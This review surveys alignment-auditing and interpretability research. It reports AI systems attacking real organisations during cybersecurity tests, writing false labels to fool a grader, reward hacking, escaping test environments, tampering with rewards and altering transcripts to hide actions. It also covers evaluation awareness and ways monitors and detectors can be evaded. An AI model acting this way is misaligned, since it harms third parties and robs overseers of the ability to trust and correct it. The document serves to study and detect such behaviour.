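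Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the topic weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably name the topic. However, some models also learned the false facts less well.

### The same quirk from different training

In Minder and colleagues' experiment, mixing could have made the traces fainter partly by weakening the behaviour itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) separated the two effects by adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made 61 models, each with about a billion weights. The quirks included treating false facts about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

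When the strength of the quirk was held roughly equal, mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The mixtures contained as much unrelated data as quirk data, the ratio at which Minder and colleagues' agents had failed.

The training method made a large difference to how readable the models were, but the method that produced the most readable models varied with the quirk, the original model and the tool. One of the hardest versions to read came from adding the quirk to the original developers' preference data and repeating the preference training, which is probably closer to how a flaw would arise in practice. Repeating the training with the data in a different order usually changed little, so the differences between methods were not just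 noise.

The researchers also trained 96 models on conversations written by models with the quirks. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned from a fine-tuned teacher, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. The rate was 5.6 percent when the teacher was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The rates may be lower in students because synthetic training data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace. A student learns the quirk from its teacher's more ordinary replies, so it may not pick up that trace.

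A benchmark could therefore rank tools misleadingly if it uses only one training method, or if it uses several but none resembles the way real flaws arise. AuditBench includes four training combinations, but all add the flaw after ordinary training.

### Damaged models

Planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that narrow training had damaged some models in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. The 80 Pando models they examined, which were trained to answer without a reason, scored 85.7 percent as high as the original Gemma on a conversation test. Their written reasoning was also easy to recognise. On a scale where 100 percent means a judge cannot tell it from the original model's reasoning, it scored 46.7 percent, which corresponds to the judge being right about 77 percent of the time.

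Such damage affects Pando's comparison between prompting and white-box tools. When the researchers asked one of the released models to explain its answer, it wrote nothing, because it had learned to produce a single word. A version they retrained with DPO on the same rule could still give a reason. Prompting may therefore have looked weak partly because training had made the models unable to explain their answers. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most after retraining.

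In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens likewise found more quirk-related words in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). But better-preserved models are not always easier to read. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three medical biases and had an agent audit 163 versions. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, revealed more about a bias towards recommending low doses for Asian patients when models kept more medical knowledge, but less about a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis when models remained better at conversation.

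Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In one model with an age bias, biased answers were about as common at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but too rare at $q = 0.6$ or below. Moving back towards the original also restored medical accuracy.

They advise against mixing in chat data, which made the models' reasoning easier to recognise in all six of their comparisons. Their unmixed models had almost no readable traces in the activations, so mixing had little to fix. These results give little support for mixing as a general rule. Researchers would do better to measure the traces and the damage in each model they train.

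### Agreement and conflict with the blind audits

The benchmarks support the suspicion that a flaw is easier to find when the model was trained on documents describing it. Having the model write as someone other than the assistant had sometimes exposed the document-trained target of the 2025 game. On AuditBench, this technique worked very well on document-trained models but hardly at all on conversation-trained models with KTO. The low success rates on those models are probably a better guide to how hard it is to find flaws that no document describes.

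The evidence on concealment is less consistent. Prompting the 2025 target to write in other roles no longer exposed its behaviour after researchers rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B. AuditBench's models were built from the same Llama model, yet scaffolded text completion still found the behaviour in 82.6 percent of runs on those trained on documents and with KTO. This may be because the tool tried up to 100 prompts at once, so even a rare revealing response could give the agent a clue.

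White-box tools rarely helped much in AuditBench, although natural language autoencoders and neuron readings had clearly helped agents in other audits. Part of the reason may be that the neuron method compared each model with its earlier version, which none of AuditBench's white-box tools did. Szablewski and colleagues found that oracles and the logit lens generally worked better with such a comparison.

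Neither AuditBench nor Pando measures false positives, unlike the sandbagging game and the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, which both included models without the behaviour being sought. AuditBench told its agent that a planted behaviour existed and did not penalise the nine other guesses. A tool that leads an agent to suspect many plausible behaviours could therefore do well in AuditBench and still be harmful in a real audit.

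Kane and colleagues use further training, which had removed sandbagging, to detect hidden behaviours. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to show it openly. With $e_p$ for the behaviour's score after training a share $p$ of the weights, and $e_1$ for the score after training all of them, they calculate

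$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

The method distinguished all seven Qwen models that had passed their check from ordinary Qwen, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

Kane and colleagues also tested the method on a flaw that nobody had planted in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Other researchers had discovered this through a large search for revealing prompts, which found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. Before training, Kane and colleagues' test prompts showed no sign of the false claims. With 5 percent of the trainable weights, $R_p$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. Part of this difference may arise because ordinary safety training opposes angry outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly. The method also requires an auditor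 to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

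## Investigations of frontier models before and after release

When developers investigate a model they plan to release, they have no deliberately planted flaw to check their findings against. They can only check whether different methods lead to the same explanation and whether that explanation predicts something they have not yet examined.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a score of zero

Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of strategy, Nanda (2025) explains that Sonnet recognised tests far better than earlier models had, so the result might reflect only how it behaved when it suspected a test.

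Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in Sonnet's activations between a prompt saying it was being tested and one saying a real user was present, then subtracted this vector during the evaluations. Sonnet seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could rerun the evaluations. Because Nanda gives no rate of misbehaviour after steering, the account is better evidence that the earlier rate of zero was unreliable than of how Sonnet behaves when it does not treat a scenario as a test.

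If Sonnet misbehaved more often after steering, it might be because it no longer represented the situation as a possible test, or because the subtracted vector also contained something else, such as general caution. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has this effect, but would not distinguish between these two explanations. If the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero, Sonnet might still be detecting the test through another representation.

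Anthropic used similar steering when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe nine alignment evaluations in which the auditors subtracted such a vector at increasing strength. In six, Opus 4.6 showed almost no evaluation awareness even without steering, either in what it wrote or in natural language autoencoder (NLA) readings. In the other three, both measures of awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. Their agreement is evidence that steering reduced awareness, but neither measure shows how Opus 4.6 would behave in real use.

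### Russian replies to English prompts

Some early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. The model answered one prompt in Russian even after the researchers replaced "vodka", the apparent cue, with "champagne", and the NLA readings for the original prompt mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. The researchers also counted the languages named in readings from five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

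The readings suggested that the model had come to focus excessively on the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a foreign-language prompt, translated into English, with an untranslated response. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect slight signs that the user was a native speaker of another language and to answer in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

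The faulty data are good evidence for this explanation whether or not the NLA readings were accurate. A search for English prompts with foreign-language responses could have found them without any interpretability tool, so the NLA was mainly useful for suggesting where to look. The claim that these data caused the behaviour is plausible but still an inference. Retraining a checkpoint without the faulty pairs would test it directly.

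The researchers also used NLAs to investigate why Opus 4.6 would work out that the answer to a problem was 24 and then repeatedly write 48. They already suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers. The readings agreed with this suspicion, but this evidence is less convincing than in the Russian case, where the readings came before the hypothesis.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

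Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The transcript alone does not show whether the model failed to read the tool's output, silently corrected it, or deliberately misled the user about it.

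The NLA readings suggested that Opus 4.6 had calculated 491 before calling the tool and went back to that number when it answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output and also influenced the answer, but less strongly, which suggests that the model did read the tool's result.

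The two methods work so differently that they should rarely make the same errors, so their agreement is good evidence for the precomputed answer. Suppressing the "91" features and checking whether the answer changed to 492 would provide even stronger evidence.

The only evidence on whether Opus 4.6 intended to deceive the user comes from the NLA. Its readings mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. But an NLA can miss something that is present, as happened when Opus 4.6 openly suspected a test, so the lack of any mention of deception at earlier tokens is only weak evidence that the model hadn't planned it. The set-up may also have encouraged the omission, because the system prompt instructed the model to report results accurately but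 also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons.

### A false label for an unseen grader

In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that a program expands into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line that set `No_macro_used=True`. The transcript shows the broken rule and the false label, but the model wrote nothing about a grader. The NLA readings described it as reasoning about a grader and treating the label as a trick to mislead the grader.

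Only the NLA supports this account of the motive in that transcript, but the model's other behaviour during training makes the account more plausible. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February after finding signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the intended task). The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended to encourage honesty.

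Even without interpretability tools, the notes show that training had taught the model to write for an unseen reviewer, but they do not establish whether it was thinking about one when it wrote the false label.

### Models that said the internet was simulated

The most extensive investigation so far began after models had done real harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Much of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed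 the targets were part of the exercise.

In September, after a much longer assessment, Anthropic revised that conclusion. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had also found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

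Claude Mythos 5 was the most concerning. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence as real but usually did not do so in context.

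The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its most harmful plan and reran the model from that point. When they added signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, as before. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

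Some of this behaviour may have come from the model continuing what it had already started. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it came last in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns followed it. These experiments show fairly clearly what changed the model's behaviour, and none required access to its activations.

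### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic also looked for internal signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text. NLA readings contained a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described it as simulated. The text around those actions did not question whether the environment was simulated.

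Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive together. The judgement counted in the NLA's output may also have come from the NLA itself. Copies of Mythos 5 classified most of this evidence as real when given it without context, and an NLA starts from such a copy. Counting the same signal in a known simulation would show how often it appears when the environment is not real.

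A second NLA result is even weaker. For 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced readings about rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these readings may describe the text rather than a hidden motive.

Anthropic tried to check this with an internal research model that was involved in another incident. Asked whether it would continue if it knew that the target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway. Ten of the 210 produced the rationalisation signal. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped did not reliably produce it. On this question, however, at most 15 of the 225 refusals ended in stopping. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such signals with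 probability

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 48\%,$$

so the comparison means little unless it included many answers to other questions.

The research model tested whether its environment was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

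Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target in its reasoning as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. This contradicted the idea that the models had simply mistaken reality for a simulation. Further proof that the company was real hardly changed how often the model interacted with the target. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. Anthropic concluded from edited transcripts and the model's answers to questions that belief about permission mattered more for this model than belief about reality.

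Answers to follow-up questions are less reliable than the edits. Opus 4.7 answered 75 percent of the time that it had authorisation, but when then asked who had granted it, it always admitted that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. A follow-up question can lead a model to make a new inference or to give the answer that the questioner seems to want. Anthropic still trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than NLAs or edited transcripts.

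Chain of thought may also reveal less because of an earlier mistake. Anthropic had found that a fraction of its training runs accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to conceal its actual reasoning. The company overhauled its training environments in spring 2026, partly to prevent this.

### Causes and newer models

Neither transcripts nor activations showed why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common during training, so the training environments do not seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding more environments designed to improve alignment reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test, but this does not explain where it came from.

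In an experiment described in August, Anthropic tested one suspected cause of the July incidents by training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce dangerous persistence, but does not establish that it caused the July incidents.

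Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure does not show how often they would attack a real system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently observed similar behaviour when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately allowed internet access. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs. The institute's records confirm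 that Mythos 5's harmful behaviour was not limited to one company's faulty set-up. In August, however, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

The two organisations published further analyses in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The same question had arisen with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. Subtracting a testing direction from the newer models might help answer it. If harmful actions increased, and subtracting random vectors had no such effect, this would suggest that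 recognising the tests had restrained the models.

### Probes for reward hacking

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reads chain of thought after the event would have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations does not rely on the model's written reasoning in the same way.

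Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes such monitors for open models. The company tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Examples of the reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions called for original work. These are much milder than attacking a company, so the rates do not measure how often the models behave dangerously.

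Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. It then searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One described computers designed to do well on a speed test but not in ordinary use, and another described a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something broader than a coding pattern.

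Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and that they worked well beyond their training examples. How useful they would be elsewhere depends on how common reward hacking is. Imagine a probe that flags 90 percent of hacking runs and 5 percent of honest ones. If half of all runs involve hacking, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 percent do, the figure is

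$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

A benchmark on which most runs involve hacking therefore makes false alarms look less troublesome than they would be in a well-behaved model.

A probe cannot establish that models "know" they are hacking, because the hacking may not depend on the signal the probe detects. The probe can still be useful as a monitor, and it takes less compute than an NLA because it needs only one dot product for each activation. Goodfire suggests using the probe's alarms to pause runs and repair faulty environments. Training a model directly to avoid the alarms would be riskier, because the model might learn to hide the signal and keep hacking.

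Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had begun reading reinforcement learning transcripts from Gemini 3 and found many oddities, though the talk does not trace any of them to a cause. Nanda also says developers may more often need to investigate why a model did something harmful. If a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, for example, investigators must determine whether it was confused or meant to do harm before anyone can know how to respond.

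OpenAI has mainly studied what models write and do. Goodfire cites tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that newer models can better control their chain of thought. It also notes that OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Both observations make any investigation that relies on transcripts alone less reliable.

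### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have mostly examined a developer's case for safety, which depends on much more than any one tool. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. It supports this with four claims, none of which alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them.

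Combining lines of evidence works well only if they do not fail together. If each line reduced the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent lines would reduce them by a factor of $3^4 = 81$. If all four had the same blind spot, the reduction could be as small as a factor of 3. Evaluation awareness could create such a blind spot, because it could affect both the assessment of current models and past experience with earlier ones. Anthropic notes in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than expected.

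Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

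The July incidents support that caution. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both reality and simulation and that could not be solved within the permitted systems.

The agreement between METR and Anthropic provides only limited independent confirmation. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. They did not examine the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has separately agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees to investigate the four incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot study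 of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had much more access this time, including to extensive non-public data. But in METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so other researchers cannot fully check the reasons for METR's conclusions.

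## Combining the methods in one audit

Auditors form a hypothesis from a model's behaviour or activations. They then intervene on the model to test whether its output depends on what the hypothesis describes, and use new prompts to test whether the explanation holds elsewhere. They may also find the source of the behaviour in the training data. No single method supports all of these inferences, and an error in one can carry into the next.

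### From a strange edit to its source

A hypothetical coding assistant sometimes reduces the logging in programs it edits. An auditor finds that one of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active during these edits is labelled "avoiding oversight". The obvious hypothesis is that the model is making itself harder to monitor.

The label could be wrong. It came from the passages that activate the feature most strongly, perhaps scenes in which spies wipe security tapes. Those passages would fit a feature for avoiding oversight, but also one for deleting records of any kind. If the auditor overlooks the second possibility, every later step will test the wrong idea.

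Connections between features can mislead in a similar way. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that a model's residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate. A large weight may therefore link two features that never occur together in real text, and an auditor could mistake that weight for part of a mechanism.

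The auditor must also decide where to intervene, and will tend to choose a part of the network that the available tools cover. An SAE usually reads one layer, a transcoder describes only the MLPs, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) works at the layer it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a representation may span several layers. If it does, suppressing the feature only at the layer the SAE reads could leave the model's behavior unchanged, even if the auditor's hypothesis is right.

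Suppose instead that the suppression works and the assistant leaves the logs alone. The edits in those runs depended on the feature, but suppressing it may have just made the model reluctant to delete anything. The same ambiguity arose when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind essay, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8 percent, and describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty of such work.

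In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues carried out the first steps of such an audit on a real case. A model answered a set of multiple-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the questions hinted at harm. Steering a single refusal feature undid most of the drop, and the researchers also tested rival explanations. This is good evidence about what caused the drop, but only for one model and one question format. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

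New prompts test whether an explanation holds beyond the situation that suggested it. A coding assistant that is avoiding oversight has no reason to weaken a bakery's log of cake orders. If it weakens that log too, "deleting records" is the better label, and an auditor who skipped this test would have mistaken an effect on one kind of prompt for a goal. Google DeepMind's team recommends such tests, including finding a minimal change to the prompt that predictably stops a behaviour. Several explanations can fit all the results so far, so the most useful prompts are those for which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour.

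The auditor might then find training tasks with a strict time limit, where programs that logged less ran faster and earned more reward. Such tasks would also explain the bakery log. But auditors look for evidence that fits their hypothesis. An auditor who still believed the first label would have looked for texts about evading surveillance, and any large collection of human writing contains plenty of those. Retraining the model without the suspected tasks would test the cause directly, but it would be expensive.

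If each of four links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole explanation would be right with probability $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. But later links can also correct earlier ones. In the example, the bakery log showed that a label was wrong, even though the intervention had seemed to confirm it.

### When two tools agree

Suppose two tools each wrongly flag 5 of every 100 problem-free models. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same problem-free model about once in 400. If the same misleading signal triggers both, they will wrongly flag the same 5 in 100, and the second tool adds no evidence.

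Tools can share a flaw because they respond to the same text. A story about a con artist could set off an SAE feature, a probe and an NLA, although the model is only representing the plot. Activation oracles and NLA verbalizers can also share flaws because both start as copies of a language model, often the one under study. If one language model labels the SAE features and also grades the NLA descriptions, it can make the same mistake in both tasks. Investigator agents built on a single model may all settle on the same early hypothesis.

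Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ as much as the NLA and the attribution graph did in the rigged-tool case. But both explained the same response to the same prompt, so their agreement could not show what the model would do on other prompts. To establish that, an auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a prediction about new prompts or a record from training.

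Researchers can measure how much two tools overlap by running both on models with known flaws. If each tool misses half of the flaws and their errors are unrelated, they should both miss about a quarter of the flaws. If they both miss 45 percent, the second tool finds few flaws that the first missed. Running both tools on models without planted flaws would show whether they also raise the same false alarms.

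### From finding nothing to there being nothing

An auditor can run follow-up tests only if the audit finds something suspicious. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it is incredibly hard to prove rigorously that a model has no circuits for deception, because researchers might just have missed them.

A clean audit can still lower the probability of a hidden objective. Let $p$ be the probability before the audit, $d$ the chance that the audit detects an objective if there is one, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm if there is none. After a clean audit, the probability is

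$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Take $p = 10$ percent and assume that $f = 5$ percent. For $d$, AuditBench supplies an average success rate of 51.3 percent on document-trained models with milder concealment and 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment. At the higher rate, the result is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.487}{0.1 \times 0.487 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 5.4\%.$$

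The table also shows what an alarm would mean under the same assumptions.

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 5.4% | 53% |
| 22.2% | 8.3% | 33% |

The 10 percent is an illustration, but the proportions are similar for any small starting probability. A clean audit roughly halves the probability at the higher detection rate and reduces it by less than a fifth at the lower rate.

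Repeating the audit helps if the errors are independent. Each clean result then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. Four clean audits would bring the probability below 1 percent at the higher detection rate, and twelve would bring it to about 1 percent at the lower rate.

Independence is unlikely, however, because some objectives may be invisible to every available tool. If one hidden objective in five is of this kind, the probability can never fall below

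$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%,$$

however many audits come back clean. The false-alarm rate drops out of this limit because the tools treat a model with an invisible objective just as they treat an innocent one.

These detection rates may not apply to unplanted flaws. AuditBench's agent was told that there was a behaviour to find and could make ten guesses. In a real audit, somebody must decide which guesses, if any, justify an alarm, so using the benchmark's rate for $d$ makes the audit look more reliable than it is. A flaw that develops during ordinary training may also leave different traces from a planted one. But the agent was a small model with a limited budget, and a developer could assign stronger agents and human experts to an audit for weeks. The true rate for unplanted flaws could therefore be below 22.2 percent or above 51.3 percent.

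Even less is known about false alarms. The main sandbagging game included three benign models and the study of overt saboteurs included two. In their final reports, the auditors wrongly accused two of these five. Five models are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, but the rate strongly affects how much an audit result means. With a detection rate of 51.3 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, a clean audit would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 8 percent instead of 5.4, and an alarm would raise it only to about 12 percent.

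The most important missing figures are the false-positive rates of individual tools on large models. An auditor would want to know how often an NLA describes a hidden motive, or a search through SAE features appears to find one, when the model has none. Measuring this requires models known to have no hidden motives, and nobody can confirm that about a frontier model. Researchers can only use models in which they did not plant a motive, and an apparent false alarm on one of these might be correct.

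### Rare triggers, cost and scattered objectives

An audit can easily miss behaviour that is rare but still common enough to matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000. An audit of 2,100 conversations, about as many as the study of overt saboteurs used for each model, would include at least one case with probability

$$1 - 0.9999^{2100} \approx 19\%.$$

In ten million real conversations, the same model would misbehave about 1,000 times. An auditor can write prompts to trigger the behaviour, but needs some idea of what triggers it. Examining the model's internals removes that need only if the objective is detectable on ordinary prompts, as it was in the 2025 auditing game, where features for reward-model biases were active before the assistant had written anything.

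Compute limits how widely auditors can use the more informative tools. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Taking 50 NLA readings from each, at up to 500 tokens a reading, would produce as many as 12 trillion tokens. A developer would therefore screen every transcript with a method that takes little compute, such as a probe, and use the more informative tools only on those it flags. Those tools would then never be used on the transcripts the probe misses, even where they might have found a problem. Google DeepMind's team adds that most existing techniques work poorly when large models reason through long chains of thought, use tools and act over many turns, which is the behaviour that now matters most.

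A harder problem is that an objective may have no single location. A model could deceive people without any component devoted to deception, by combining a general ability to plan, an understanding of how people react, and an aim that honesty would obstruct. Each of these has harmless uses; for example, predicting how a reader will react also helps a model explain things clearly. The model would lie only because a lie served its aim in that situation. Deleting a deception feature might stop familiar kinds of lie, but the model could still work out new ones. An agent can also write down part of a plan and read it again many steps later, so no single activation needs to contain the whole plan.

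Any detector also becomes less useful if training rewards a model for passing it, since the model may learn to pass while still having the behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

### How much understanding to aim for

The most ambitious response to these obstacles is full reverse-engineering, which Turner and colleagues describe as reading a network like a computer program, with an account of its computation that holds in every context. Only something close to this would let an auditor work out what a model would do in untested situations, so it is the best answer to the problem of clean audits, but it is a long way off. Until Turner and colleagues published their study in August 2026, researchers could not point to specific misleading weights in any trained transformer, and the transformer in the study has only one layer.

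In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set a somewhat less demanding goal of a scan, similar to an MRI, that would be highly likely to find problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. Such a scan would not need to explain everything in a model, but it would need much higher detection rates than AuditBench measured.

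In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from full reverse-engineering over the previous year. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few features, but it could not tell what a somewhat lower error meant in practice. It learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was largely false. The team now recommends choosing a task that stands in for the real goal, such as finding a planted objective, and trying the simplest methods first. On Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than Anthropic's simple steering vector.

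The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but regards it as one bet among several and would judge it by the same kind of task. It also acknowledges that a task can be a poor stand-in for the real problem. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark of such admissions and fail on strategic deception.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about what this approach might rule out. One argued that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from more limited steps. The disagreement is partly about time, since the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five.

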